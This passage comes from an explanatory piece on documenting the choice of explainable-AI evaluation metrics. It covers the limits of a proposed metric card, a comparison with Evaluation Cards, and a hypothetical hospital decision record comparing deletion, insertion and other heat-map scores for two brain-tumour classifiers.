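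The person who fills in the card may also not know where the metric will be used. Someone who invents a metric for photographs can't know that a hospital will later use it on brain scans. The deletion card deals with this by giving a conditional priority, which is useful, but the hospital still has to decide whether its case meets the condition.

The card also doesn't prevent researchers from writing the reason after they see the results. It has no field for when they chose the priority or which other metrics they tried. A researcher could run deletion and insertion, see that deletion favours a preferred method, and then write that the intended use is a safety audit. The lender who announces a preference for distance after seeing the options does the same thing.

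Finally, nobody appears to have tested whether the card changes how researchers choose or report metrics. Gipiškis and Kurasova presented it at a 2026 workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference, and no other group appears to have published a completed card. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card could fail without wider adoption. They suggest adding it to the checklists that conferences already use, starting with workshops, and having language models draft the factual fields while researchers write the ones that need judgement. They expect the strongest incentive would probably be a requirement enforced by reviewers.

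A similarly named scheme, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), covers reports of AI evaluations in general. It lets evaluators leave fields blank, while the XAI card requires a short justification for any field marked as not applicable. The stricter rule is better for the fields on gaming risk and disagreements, because a researcher with something to hide would leave those blank first.

### A record of the decision

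The organisation that uses an explanation needs its own record of the choice, because it knows the purpose and is responsible for the result. It should write down the purpose, which property comes first and the minimum standard before anyone sees the scores. Afterwards it should add every metric it ran, any conflicts between them, and how much the result depends on settings and weights.

Suppose a hospital uses a network trained in the ordinary way to classify brain tumours. A supplier offers the version trained for consistent heat maps and says its explanations are more faithful. Akter and colleagues measured the scores below for the two kinds of training, but the rest of the case is hypothetical.

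| Entry | The hospital's record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Show a radiologist which parts of a scan the prediction depended on |
| Priority, fixed before testing | Fidelity, measured by deletion, because the radiologist will assume that the prediction needed the highlighted areas |
| Minimum, fixed before testing | The new network must beat the current one on deletion by more than the standard deviation across patient groups. Its heat maps must also beat random ones. |
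| Every metric run (current network, then new) | Deletion 0.36, 0.41 (lower is better); insertion 0.73, 0.78; IROF 0.57, 0.57; hottest pixel inside the tumour 27.24%, 36.02%; accuracy 93.63%, 94.87% |
| Conflicts | Insertion favours the new network and deletion favours the current one. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviations. |
| Sensitivity to settings | Unknown. The study used one random seed and one set of metric settings. |
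| Sensitivity to weights | None, because a better match with the tumour can't make up for lower fidelity |
| Missing tests | Comparison with random heat maps; trial with radiologists |
| Decision | Keep the current network and reject the claim of better fidelity |
| Who decided | The head of radiology and a patient-safety officer; the supplier had no vote |
| What would reopen the choice | A new version of either network, a different scanner, results with other settings, or a trial in which radiologists make better decisions with the new heat maps |

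The first three entries in the record let the hospital see that the new network missed a standard set in advance. Without them, the supplier could have called the new network an improvement by pointing to its insertion score and its better match with the tumour. The hospital can also see from the record that nobody has tested the current network's heat maps against random ones, so the decision to keep that network is not evidence that its explanations are good enough to show to radiologists.

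The hospital should give a dated copy of the first three entries to someone outside the project, such as an ethics committee, before testing begins. Otherwise it could rewrite them to fit the scores. The copy won't show whether someone ran a test in private and left it out. If the scores come from the supplier, the hospital or an independent laboratory should repeat the tests on the hospital's own scans, using settings the supplier did not choose.
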